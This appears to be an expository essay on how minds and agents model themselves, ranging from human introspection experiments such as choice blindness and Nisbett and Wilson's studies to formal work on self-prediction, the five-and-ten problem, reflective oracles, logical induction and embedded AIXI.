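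A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where every connection leads would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The connections have patterns, so a compressed list would be shorter. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second. If a person talked about herself for sixteen hours a day for eighty years, she would produce about 67 billion bits, or roughly one fifty-thousandth of the plain list. She presumably knows things about herself that she can't put into words, but to match the list, her self-model M would have to hold tens of thousands of times as much as she could ever say.

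R also keeps changing, and M may change with it in a misleading way. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while the control group remembered their old opinions accurately. Unlike the delayed copy of R, which kept an old state and missed the present one, these people's self-models kept the present opinion and lost the old one, so they didn't notice that they had changed their minds.

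### How people know what they believe

One part of a human self-model, knowledge of one's own beliefs, may still require almost nothing beyond the beliefs themselves. Suppose Clare sees rain and believes that it is raining. She also knows that she believes it. Philosophers disagree about what this knowledge requires.

David Armstrong argued in 1968 that introspection is a kind of inner sense. One mechanism in the brain scans other states of the brain and produces beliefs about them, much as the sense of bodily position produces beliefs about one's limbs. The scanner is separate from the state it scans and connected to it only by cause and effect, so it can miss a state or report one that isn't there. Armstrong answered the regress objection by saying that a further mechanism might scan the scanner, but the series has to end with a scanner that nothing scans. He accepted that this leaves the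 self-model incomplete.

On this account, M is the output of an instrument. If Clare's scanner never made a mistake, an engineer would need to describe only the scanner, and its reports would add no information. If it misread 3% of 1,000 yes-or-no facts about what she believes, the reports would add about 194 bits, as in the earlier example of a copy with scattered errors.

The best-known objection is Sydney Shoemaker's. If self-knowledge depends on a separate mechanism, someone should be able to lose the mechanism and keep everything else. Shoemaker called such a person self-blind. She would be rational and understand what a belief is, but could learn about her own beliefs only by watching her behaviour, as a stranger would. Shoemaker thought this was impossible. Suppose someone asked her about the weather and she answered "It's raining". Being rational, she would see that adding "but I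 don't believe it" would be absurd. She would soon say "I believe it's raining" whenever other people would, so it is hard to see what she would be missing.

A defender of inner sense can reply that this shows only that Clare could manage without a scanner. Someone who loses the sense of bodily position can learn to check by eye whether her arm is raised, but it doesn't follow that everyone else does the same. The reply is more convincing for itches and pains than for beliefs, because an itch has no counterpart in the outside world for Clare to check instead.

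Shoemaker's example suggests a method that takes much less work. In work published in 1982, Gareth Evans pointed out that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if asked whether there will be one. You think about governments and armies without looking inside yourself. Philosophers call this transparency, because you see through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

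Alex Byrne turned the idea into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Someone who notices that it is raining and follows the rule concludes that she believes it is raining. Byrne calls this kind of account economical because it uses only abilities that people already need for learning about other things.

The obvious objection is that this is terrible reasoning. Rain is poor evidence about what Clare believes, since it often falls without her knowing. Byrne replies that the rule can't lead her astray in the way bad reasoning usually does. To follow it, she has to recognise that it is raining, which involves believing that it is, so her conclusion is true. It would still be true if the "rain" came from a garden hose, because it depends on her believing the premise, whether or not the premise is true.

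This seems to be the closest a human mind comes to fitting the redundancy argument. If R contains the belief that it is raining, the rule "put 'I believe that' in front" produces the matching part of M. The same rule works for every belief, so Clare doesn't need to store a second list. She does need the concept of belief and a way of thinking of herself that, as Perry and Lewis showed, a description alone can't supply.

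Transparency has limits even for beliefs. Asking Clare whether she thinks Paris has more than thirty bridges may cause her to form an opinion she didn't have before. Her answer is then correct about R after the question but wrong about R before it. It also isn't obvious how to extend the method to other states. Byrne tries to do so for desires, for example by having people consider what would be desirable, but someone can see that going to the dentist is desirable and still not want to go. It seems reasonable to accept transparency for beliefs and something closer to Armstrong's scanner for sensations. Neither method helps much in finding out *why* one believes or chooses something.

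### Stockings and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson collected evidence that people are bad at explaining their own choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no, and many seemed to suspect that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

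In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took a word-association test. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. If the pairs only ever added target answers, about half of those answers would not have occurred without them. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer, instead offering explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some words no students reported any influence, and for others many more reported it than the pair could have affected.

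Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories they mostly share with those around them, rather than by observing the actual causes. If so, a stranger who hears only a summary of the situation should give the same explanation. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details in the file, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings, and observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings.

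| Quality | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated with the true effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of introspection if an outsider could have done as well. This is a useful standard for any claim that a system has privileged access to itself, meaning that it can learn some facts about itself better than outsiders with the same data can.

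Their results don't fully support this conclusion. Each correlation in the table appears to compare only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few points, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual level, so the low figures in the last column don't rule out a fair amount of accuracy. Averages also can't show whether a particular woman was right about herself. Critics reanalysed the job study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people are supposed to be unable to observe.

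Nisbett and Wilson made some of the other criticisms themselves. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some people who chose the right-hand stockings would have chosen them anyway, so they were correct to say position made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports.

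### Swapped photographs

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but we can't tell from it which individuals gave false explanations. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to give the participant the photograph he or she had rejected. The participant picked it up and explained why he or she had chosen it.

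Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. When the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

Three raters, who didn't know which trials involved a swap, scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. Their scores did not differ between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices that people had never made. Some explanations must have been invented, because they praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Others referred to the face that the participant had really chosen. For example, one participant praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. So the original preference sometimes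 remained in R and affected the explanation even when the participant missed the swap.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. The effect extends beyond faces. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports that shoppers choosing between jams or teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions, and notes that many participants in earlier experiments missed such changes even after researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure.

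The experiment shows that a false explanation can feel as natural as a true one, so confidence is a poor guide to whether M is right. It doesn't establish the more radical reading that Johansson and his colleagues mention, on which people invent most of their explanations, even for real choices. A participant may have known exactly why she preferred the first face and then lost track of which face it was, in which case the failure was in her memory for faces rather than her introspection.

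Transparency may explain why people make these mistakes so easily. Clare can find out whether she believes a pair of stockings is well made by looking at it. If she wants to know why she chose that pair, she may look at it again and notice the fine weave. But the weave can't explain why she preferred it to three identical pairs. Similarly, a participant who looks at the photograph in his hand will find reasons for liking that face, whether or not he chose it.

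### When mistakes add information

By the redundancy argument's own measure, human self-models add information partly by being mistaken. If a man chooses a blonde woman's photograph and then says he chose her for her dark hair, an engineer who has recorded his original choice still has to record the false explanation. Suppose the man chooses from fifteen pairs of photographs, his choice is swapped for the other photograph in three of them, and he doesn't notice. His self-model M now lists the wrong face for those three pairs. Three pairs can be picked from fifteen in 455 ways, so an engineer who knows every face he pointed at needs up to log₂ 455 ≈ 8.8 more bits to specify which choices M has wrong.

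People's mistakes about themselves may not add much information, because only unpredictable mistakes take many bits to describe, and observers in Nisbett and Wilson's studies could predict a lot of them. An engineer who knows that people expect a good weave to influence shoppers can predict how a shopper will explain her choice. The shopper's own brain contains that theory too, so if the engineer counts it as part of R, the rest of the system, then R largely determines her false explanation. A student who always denies that word cues affected him adds no bits, although he is wrong about roughly half of the target answers he gave after learning a cue. A self-model can therefore be both redundant and false. Personal misconceptions, such as a good singer's belief that she is tone-deaf, take more bits to describe than those everyone shares.

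### Being told what you will choose

So far, M has been wrong because of ignorance or bad theories. In 1960, the physicist Donald MacKay argued that predictions of a person's own choices face a further obstacle, which perfect brain science would not remove.

Suppose a scientist who knows everything about Clare's brain predicts at noon that she will order tea at four. MacKay's argument has four steps.

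1. Whatever goes through Clare's mind shows up in the physical activity of her brain, which was MacKay's working assumption.
2. The scientist started from a description of her brain in which she doesn't believe the prediction.
3. If she came to believe it, her brain would change and the description would be out of date. She therefore has no guarantee that she would be right to believe it.
4. The scientist could work out a new prediction that allows for her believing it. She would be right if she believed this one. But if she didn't, the calculation would no longer apply, so she wouldn't be making a mistake.

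In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay says a claim deserves someone's "unconditional assent" if accepting the theory and the data commits her to it, whether she likes it or not. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse meets this standard, because the eclipse will happen whatever anyone believes. Onlookers who say nothing to Clare should also give the scientist's first prediction their unconditional assent. Clare does not have to, and MacKay thought this left her free even if her brain is completely deterministic.

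Tinker, who defends MacKay in *God's Foreknowledge and Prophecy*, discusses an objection from the philosopher William Hasker. Hasker argues that if the scientist plans to tell Clare the prediction, he has already allowed for the effect of telling her. If he has correctly predicted that she will believe him, she will not disbelieve him, so it is hard to see how the outcome is up to her. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what she is rationally obliged to believe with what she is psychologically able to believe. That reply is fair, but it limits MacKay's conclusion to which beliefs Clare's evidence requires, while people who worry about free will usually want to know whether she could have done anything else.

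Fink objects in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that some predictions can account for their own effects and so stay true when the person they describe hears them. How often this is possible depends on how the person reacts.

| Clare's habit | What she orders if told "tea" | What she orders if told "coffee" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has tea | Tea | Tea | "Tea" |
| Goes along with predictions | Tea | Coffee | Both |
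| Defies predictions | Coffee | Tea | Neither |

If Clare goes along with predictions, MacKay is right that she can make either one true by believing it. If she defies them, no prediction announced to her can be correct. The same problem arose with the cell of R that always contradicted M. The scientist could still write the right answer and keep it in a sealed envelope. A very short program can also defy predictions, so this kind of unpredictability is not evidence of free will.

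The first row is more damaging to MacKay. If Clare will order tea whatever she is told or believes about it, she would be wrong to reject the prediction. Believing it would still make a full description of her brain out of date, but it wouldn't change her order. Most predictions people make about themselves are like this. Someone who expects to be at work on Monday doesn't usually make it less likely by expecting it. MacKay made an exception for outcomes whose causes no longer depend on the state of the person's cognitive mechanism, but Clare's habit is a fact about her brain, so the exception doesn't seem to cover it. Cases like Clare's also show that Takács goes too far in arguing that no physical agent can predict itself.

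Fink concludes that someone who is still making up her mind simply doesn't know what she will decide. He thinks this ignorance is essential to free choice, but sees no need for a special logical status. His conclusion seems right and fits the rest of the evidence. The scientist with the envelope can describe everything about Clare, including her beliefs about her own choice, so MacKay's argument doesn't change how many bits M adds. It limits what M can correctly contain when its contents influence the choice.

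### "Too simple to understand itself"

People usually credit the physicist Emerson Pugh with the remark that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The remark is plausible if understanding a brain means simulating it exactly, because a brain has no room for a full copy of itself and couldn't run one fast enough to predict its own next step.

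Understanding a brain means being able to answer a wide range of questions about how it works. A summary may be enough for that, as the gas laws are for a gas. A doctor who understands the heart can explain what each valve does and predict what happens if one leaks, without tracking billions of cells.

A fairly short summary may exist. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most about 6 billion bits, around 600,000 times less than the list of connections. The genome therefore can't specify each connection. It contributes rules for growing a brain, and chance and experience determine much of the rest. What human brains have in common may have a far shorter description than any particular brain, although the genome works only inside a living cell, which also needs describing. A short description can still be hard to use, just as a short program for factoring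 a large number can take a very long time to run.

The remark also assumes that a brain's complexity always grows faster than its ability to understand, which is not guaranteed. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and certainly doesn't understand them, so a brain's simplicity doesn't ensure that its owner can understand it. People are much better placed to understand the worm, and they have had a nearly complete map of its neural connections since 1986, but they still can't predict much of its behaviour from the map alone. Researchers' brains are easily large enough to store the whole map, perhaps with practice, but researchers lack an account of how the connections produce the behaviour.

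## Agents that know their own source code

A computer program can have a full map of itself but make few predictions from it, as is the case for researchers studying the worm. A programmer can use the method behind quines to give an agent (here, a program that chooses an action) a complete copy of its own code.

An agent that knows its own source code comes much closer than a human brain to meeting the conditions of the redundancy argument. The rule "copy this text" is very short, and it determines the self-model M from the rest of the agent, R. M has room for everything in R, including the instructions that read M, and it stays correct until someone changes the program. M leaves out the agent's running state, as any quine does.

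The code of such an agent also determines its action. An engineer who has written down the code can describe the action as "whatever this program outputs", so the action adds almost no bits to the description either. But the agent can have every line of its code and still not know what it will do, because working that out takes computation. With limited time, it may extract very little usable information about its action from the code.

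### Why an agent cannot always predict itself

Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect predictor, P. Given the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, P is supposed to predict which. A critic then writes a program C that does three things:

1. It obtains its own code, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. It runs P on that code.
3. It outputs the opposite of P's prediction.

If P predicts 0, C outputs 1, and if P predicts 1, C outputs 0. If P runs forever without making a prediction, C never outputs anything. So P either gets C wrong or gives no answer. The proof doesn't depend on how P works, so a cleverer predictor would do no better. For example, P might run whatever program it receives and report the output. This P never makes a wrong prediction, but it never finishes when given C, because C begins by running P on C, which runs C again, and so on.

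If we treat P as part of C, C is an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, so it can't predict itself correctly. The cell of R that always contradicted M is a small example. Other programs may still predict C, as long as C doesn't run them. Similarly, the scientist kept his prediction of Clare's order in a sealed envelope, where she couldn't see it.

Most agents don't defy their own predictions, but even they can't find out what they will do by completing a simulation of themselves before they act. Suppose that simulating one step takes at least one step, and that an agent acts at step 1,000. It would have to simulate 1,000 steps and then act, which takes at least 1,001 steps. The same contradiction arises for any other step, so an agent that must finish the simulation before acting never acts.

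A program can sometimes use a shortcut to predict its own output. If its last line is "output 5" and it always reaches that line, it can predict its output by reading the line. An agent can also choose an action first and then correctly predict that it will take it, but that prediction doesn't help it choose.

The same loop can arise between two agents. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code. If each simulates the other before choosing, neither simulation ever finishes. If both could predict correctly, there would be a contradiction, because the player who was going to lose would switch. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who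 pointed out that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also cause trouble when an agent has plenty of time and an easy choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent A that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe U pays whatever A takes. Each program can refer to the other's code by quining.

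```
Agent A:
  For a fixed time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
    "If A outputs 5, U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, U outputs y",
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
  If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
  Otherwise, output 10.
```

Universe U:
  Output whatever A outputs.
```

If A has enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though taking the $5 doesn't pay more. The design looks sensible because A takes the $5 only if it can prove that doing so pays more.

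The reason is Löb's theorem. If a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P could therefore prove every P, including false ones. This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless for every P.

The proof of the theorem uses a construction similar to a quine. Let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P", and suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P".

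1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. From that and L, it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P. Together with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then P".
3. The conclusion of step 2 is L itself, so the system has just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows by step 2.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "If A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0". In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of P is true if A does not output 10, even though U would pay $10 if A did.

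1. Suppose P has a proof that A has time to find. A's search then finds it, or finds another proof with x greater than y, and A outputs 5.
2. U copies A, so U outputs 5, and the first half of P is true.
3. A doesn't output 10, so the second half of P is true as well. It would be true whatever number it gave for U's output.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. A can prove this much from its own code and U's.
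5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof has no errors and P is true, but A is wrongly designed to treat P as a guide to what would happen if it took the $10. P is no guide to that, since its second half is true only because A doesn't take the $10. More time to think doesn't help. With a very short search, A would find no proof and take the $10 by default.

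An agent that knew less about itself could avoid the problem. Suppose its designer gives it U with a blank in place of A, so that it can calculate what U outputs with 5 or 10 in the blank. It would get 5 and 10, so it would take the $10. A has all of that information plus its own code, and does worse. The code adds nothing to an engineer's description of A and U, so self-knowledge can change a decision without adding information, and here it makes the decision worse.

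Some obvious repairs don't work reliably. A could search for proofs about the payoffs of both actions, starting with the shortest, and take the action with the higher payoff according to the first proof it finds. In this simple universe it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But someone could rewrite U to compute the same outputs in a much more complicated way. The genuine proof would then get longer, while the spurious one would stay about as short, because it doesn't need to include the details of U's computation.

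Another suggestion is that a real agent is never completely certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This at least avoids division by zero in agents that use probabilities. Such an agent estimates how good an action is by dividing the probability of taking the action and getting a good result by the probability of taking the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, both probabilities are zero. A small chance of hardware failure gives it an estimate, but possibly a misleading one. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may expect turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, and so keep turning left even if the road to the right is better.

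Deliberate experiments work better. If an agent occasionally tries each action at times it can't predict, it will sometimes take the $10 and learn what it pays, even if it wrongly prefers the $5. But an unexpected action can have a different effect from the same action done habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read applicants' source code. A single random theft may go unpunished, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't be hired. The experiment would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

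People seem to take the $10 without difficulty. Someone certain she will take it might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The agent in the five-and-ten problem instead makes its absurd prediction about the $10, the better option.

### A model that the agent consults

Unlike A, the agent with a blank in place of A has a model that gives an outcome for every action, including the ones it won't take. The title of Garrabrant's 2018 post, *(A → B) → A*, is a formula for agents of this kind, in which A stands for an action and B for an outcome. A → B is a model that gives the outcome of each action, and the whole formula describes something that takes such a model and returns an action.

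The agent's action depends only on its model of the outcome, which exists before the agent acts. The outcome then depends on the action, so there is no loop in time and no regress.

Such an agent can be hard to tell from a program that merely behaves like one. Suppose an agent has $1, can invest any part of it, and gets back one and a half times what it invests. The agent consults its model and invests the whole dollar. Another program has no model and always invests $1. Anyone who watches the two without interfering will see them do the same thing every time.

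The agent and the other program behave differently if an experimenter fixes the payout at $1.50 whatever the investment, and the agent's model changes to match. The agent then has no reason to invest, so it keeps its dollar, collects the payout and ends up with $2.50. The other program still invests $1.

The prediction that the agent will change its behaviour assumes that its model matches the world. If we let the two differ, we can see which one the agent responds to.

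| Intervention | Program that always invests $1 | Agent that consults a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 |
| Fix the payout at $1.50 and update the model | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 | Invests nothing, ends with $2.50 |
| Fix the payout but leave the model alone | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 |
| Leave the payout alone but change the model to a fixed payout | Invests $1, ends with $1.50 | Invests nothing, ends with $1 |

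Changing a system's self-model, M, is a good way to test whether the system uses it. If the change affects what the system does, the system uses M. M may also be redundant, and the system may behave exactly as it would without it.

The example also shows where the five-and-ten agent goes wrong. It needs a model of type A → B, and tries to build one from true sentences about a world in which it takes only one action. Those sentences determine the outcome of that action but not of the other, so a spurious proof can supply any number for the other outcome. Substituting different actions into U avoids this, but someone first has to identify which part of the universe is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant regard this identification as most of the work. It gets harder if U contains a second copy of A, because it is then unclear whether to replace one copy or both.

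### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues used randomness to fix the loop that arises when two programs try to simulate each other. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query. An oracle that determines which ordinary programs halt would not help the players of Matching Pennies, because it can't predict programs that use it, as the players would.

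A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

That last rule is enough to handle a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Let M query whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 50%, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

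- If q is below 50%, M outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always answer yes, which would make q 100%.
- If q is above 50%, M outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always answer no, which would make q zero.
- If q is exactly 50%, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

So the oracle answers yes half the time, and every rule is satisfied. M can know the exact probability of its action, though not which action it will take. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that follows the rules for all such questions at once, provided the programs are certain to halt and output 0 or 1. (A slightly different rule covers programs that might not halt.)

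An agent with two possible actions can make its decision with a single question. In one of their examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If we count $20 as a utility of 1 and $15 as 0.75, the agent describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether this is greater than 50%. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. If the payoffs depended on other agents, calculating them directly might lead to an endless loop, but the oracle can still answer. When several such agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time.

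The example has the same form as the five-and-ten problem, and the agent makes the right choice. But Fallenstein and colleagues assume from the start that the agent has a model of what each action would cause. Although the oracle removes the obstacle to predicting agents that are predicting you, it doesn't help an agent work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that a program can approximate one with estimates that eventually come as close as anyone likes, though there is no general way to tell how close they are at any moment. The paper applies this result to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which is to find beliefs under which every player gives some probability to the strategies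 the others actually use. The problem is difficult because each player's best strategy depends on what the others believe about her. The paper's solution covers every computable strategy and the best responses to those strategies.

Wyeth and colleagues also apply the method to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. Self-AIXI predicts how it will behave later and chooses the best next action given that prediction, so its self-model replaces much of the planning. This requires consistent beliefs about its own behaviour, which a reflective oracle can provide.

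### Betting on one's own beliefs

Logical induction needs no oracle, and an ordinary program can carry it out, though very slowly. The method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. One such statement might be that a certain program will output 1, so a reasoner could use the method to estimate the result of a computation it has no time to finish. *Logical Induction* (2016) sets out the method in full, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

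The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The reasoner publishes new prices each day. It is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices never came to reflect some pattern that an efficient program could find, a trader could keep profiting from the error without limit, so a logical inductor has to learn every such pattern eventually.

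The inductor can learn about its own prices. For example, a series might contain one statement for each day, each paired with a second statement: "Today's price for the first statement is above 70 cents." As long as an efficient program can generate the series, the inductor learns to price the second statement close to $1 when it is true and close to zero when it is false. The guarantee doesn't cover prices too close to 70 cents, but this margin shrinks towards zero over time.

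That small margin also protects the inductor from paradoxical statements such as "Today's price for this statement is below 80 cents." If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the statement would be true and a share would pay $1, so traders would buy and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, a share would be worthless, so they would sell and push it down. Over a series of such statements, the price settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profitably guess which side it will fall on. A reflective oracle avoids such contradictions by answering at random, whereas a logical inductor avoids them by never knowing its own prices exactly.

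A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs, in the sense that it doesn't expect them to be higher or lower on average than its present ones. But it shouldn't defer to them on everything. If it learned today that tomorrow's price for "Tomorrow's price for this statement is below 80 cents" will be 90 cents, it should conclude that the statement is false, even though tomorrow it will be 90% confident that the statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version of self-trust in which the inductor knows its future prices only to limited precision.

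These results describe the long run and guarantee very little about any particular day. *Logical Induction* notes that someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the reasoner would still qualify as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their method uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, and that it is unclear whether it gives good answers about "counterpossibilities", meaning what would follow if something logically impossible were true. The five-and-ten agent needs such an answer, because its code makes taking the $10 impossible.

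### AIXI as part of its own world

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It treats itself as outside the environment, like someone playing a video game. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

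A natural way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its observations, as if the same laws produced both. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this version joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail. In a forum post with the same title, Wyeth (2025) says he looked for a solid formal proof and couldn't find one.

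Wyeth and Hutter began with about the simplest environment possible, in which each observation copies the agent's last action. They proved that for some endless sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole series of correct observations falls towards zero. The original AIXI does learn the rule, because "observations copy actions" is one of the environments it considers, and it takes actions as given instead of modelling them.

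Joint AIXI has trouble because it weights each hypothesis partly by how well it predicts the agent's actions. If those actions follow a pattern that no program could generate, the actions can keep shifting weight between hypotheses, including those that get the observations wrong.

Some of joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at each step to add up to 1 solves part of the problem, because joint AIXI then learns to predict the observations in any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is still open.

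The failure that Wyeth and Hutter proved requires an adversary to choose the actions. In practice, joint AIXI would choose them, and it might never produce a sequence that confuses it. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. Their results disprove a general guarantee that it will learn, but they don't prove that it fails when it chooses its own actions.

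They are more optimistic about a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle. This agent belongs to the same class of programs as the environments it considers, so it can treat itself as one more thing to predict. But it still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) base a theory of multi-agent learning on self-prediction. Their agents hold beliefs about whole *universes*, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. An agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and therefore what kind of agent it is. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs on both.

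Such an agent learns about itself largely by watching what it does, much as Shoemaker imagined a self-blind person would, so it doesn't need a quine. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents are learning and changing. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains agents that are reasoning about one another. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet it for a class of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

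An agent's own action can now be evidence about other agents. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. But suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s. Its expected payoffs are

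- cooperate: 3 × s
- defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

so it should cooperate if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. For exact copies, s is 100%.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is good reasoning. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, and it recommends defection because neither copy's choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of its world. Their theorems show how agents that reason this way end up behaving, which isn't enough to settle whether agents should reason this way.

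The theory also gives agents a reason to expect others like themselves, which is a form of the redundancy argument. Suppose one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing a second, unrelated agent takes about another 1,000 bits, but "and a copy of it" might take only 20. The theory's idealised agents halve the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description, so the copy begins with odds of roughly one in a million, compared with one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for any particular unrelated program. A copy is still unlikely at first, because the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible unrelated programs together have far more weight. If an unrelated agent would match the first agent's yes-or-no choices half the time, each match doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy, and the odds are even after about twenty matches in a row.

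So a second copy of an agent can add almost no bits to the description of a universe and still greatly change what the agent should expect and do. However, the agent's convergence on the truth is limited because it observes only the results of actions it takes. If it almost never takes the $10, it may have little evidence about what happens when it does, and those occasions may be unusual. Demski and Garrabrant's worry about the cosmic ray therefore seems to apply to these agents too, unless they experiment.

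## Language models that predict and report on themselves

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The code that runs it is short and similar across many models. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text. Llama 3.1 70B has about 70 billion of them. Someone who had read its code but not its weights couldn't tell whether it could write French.

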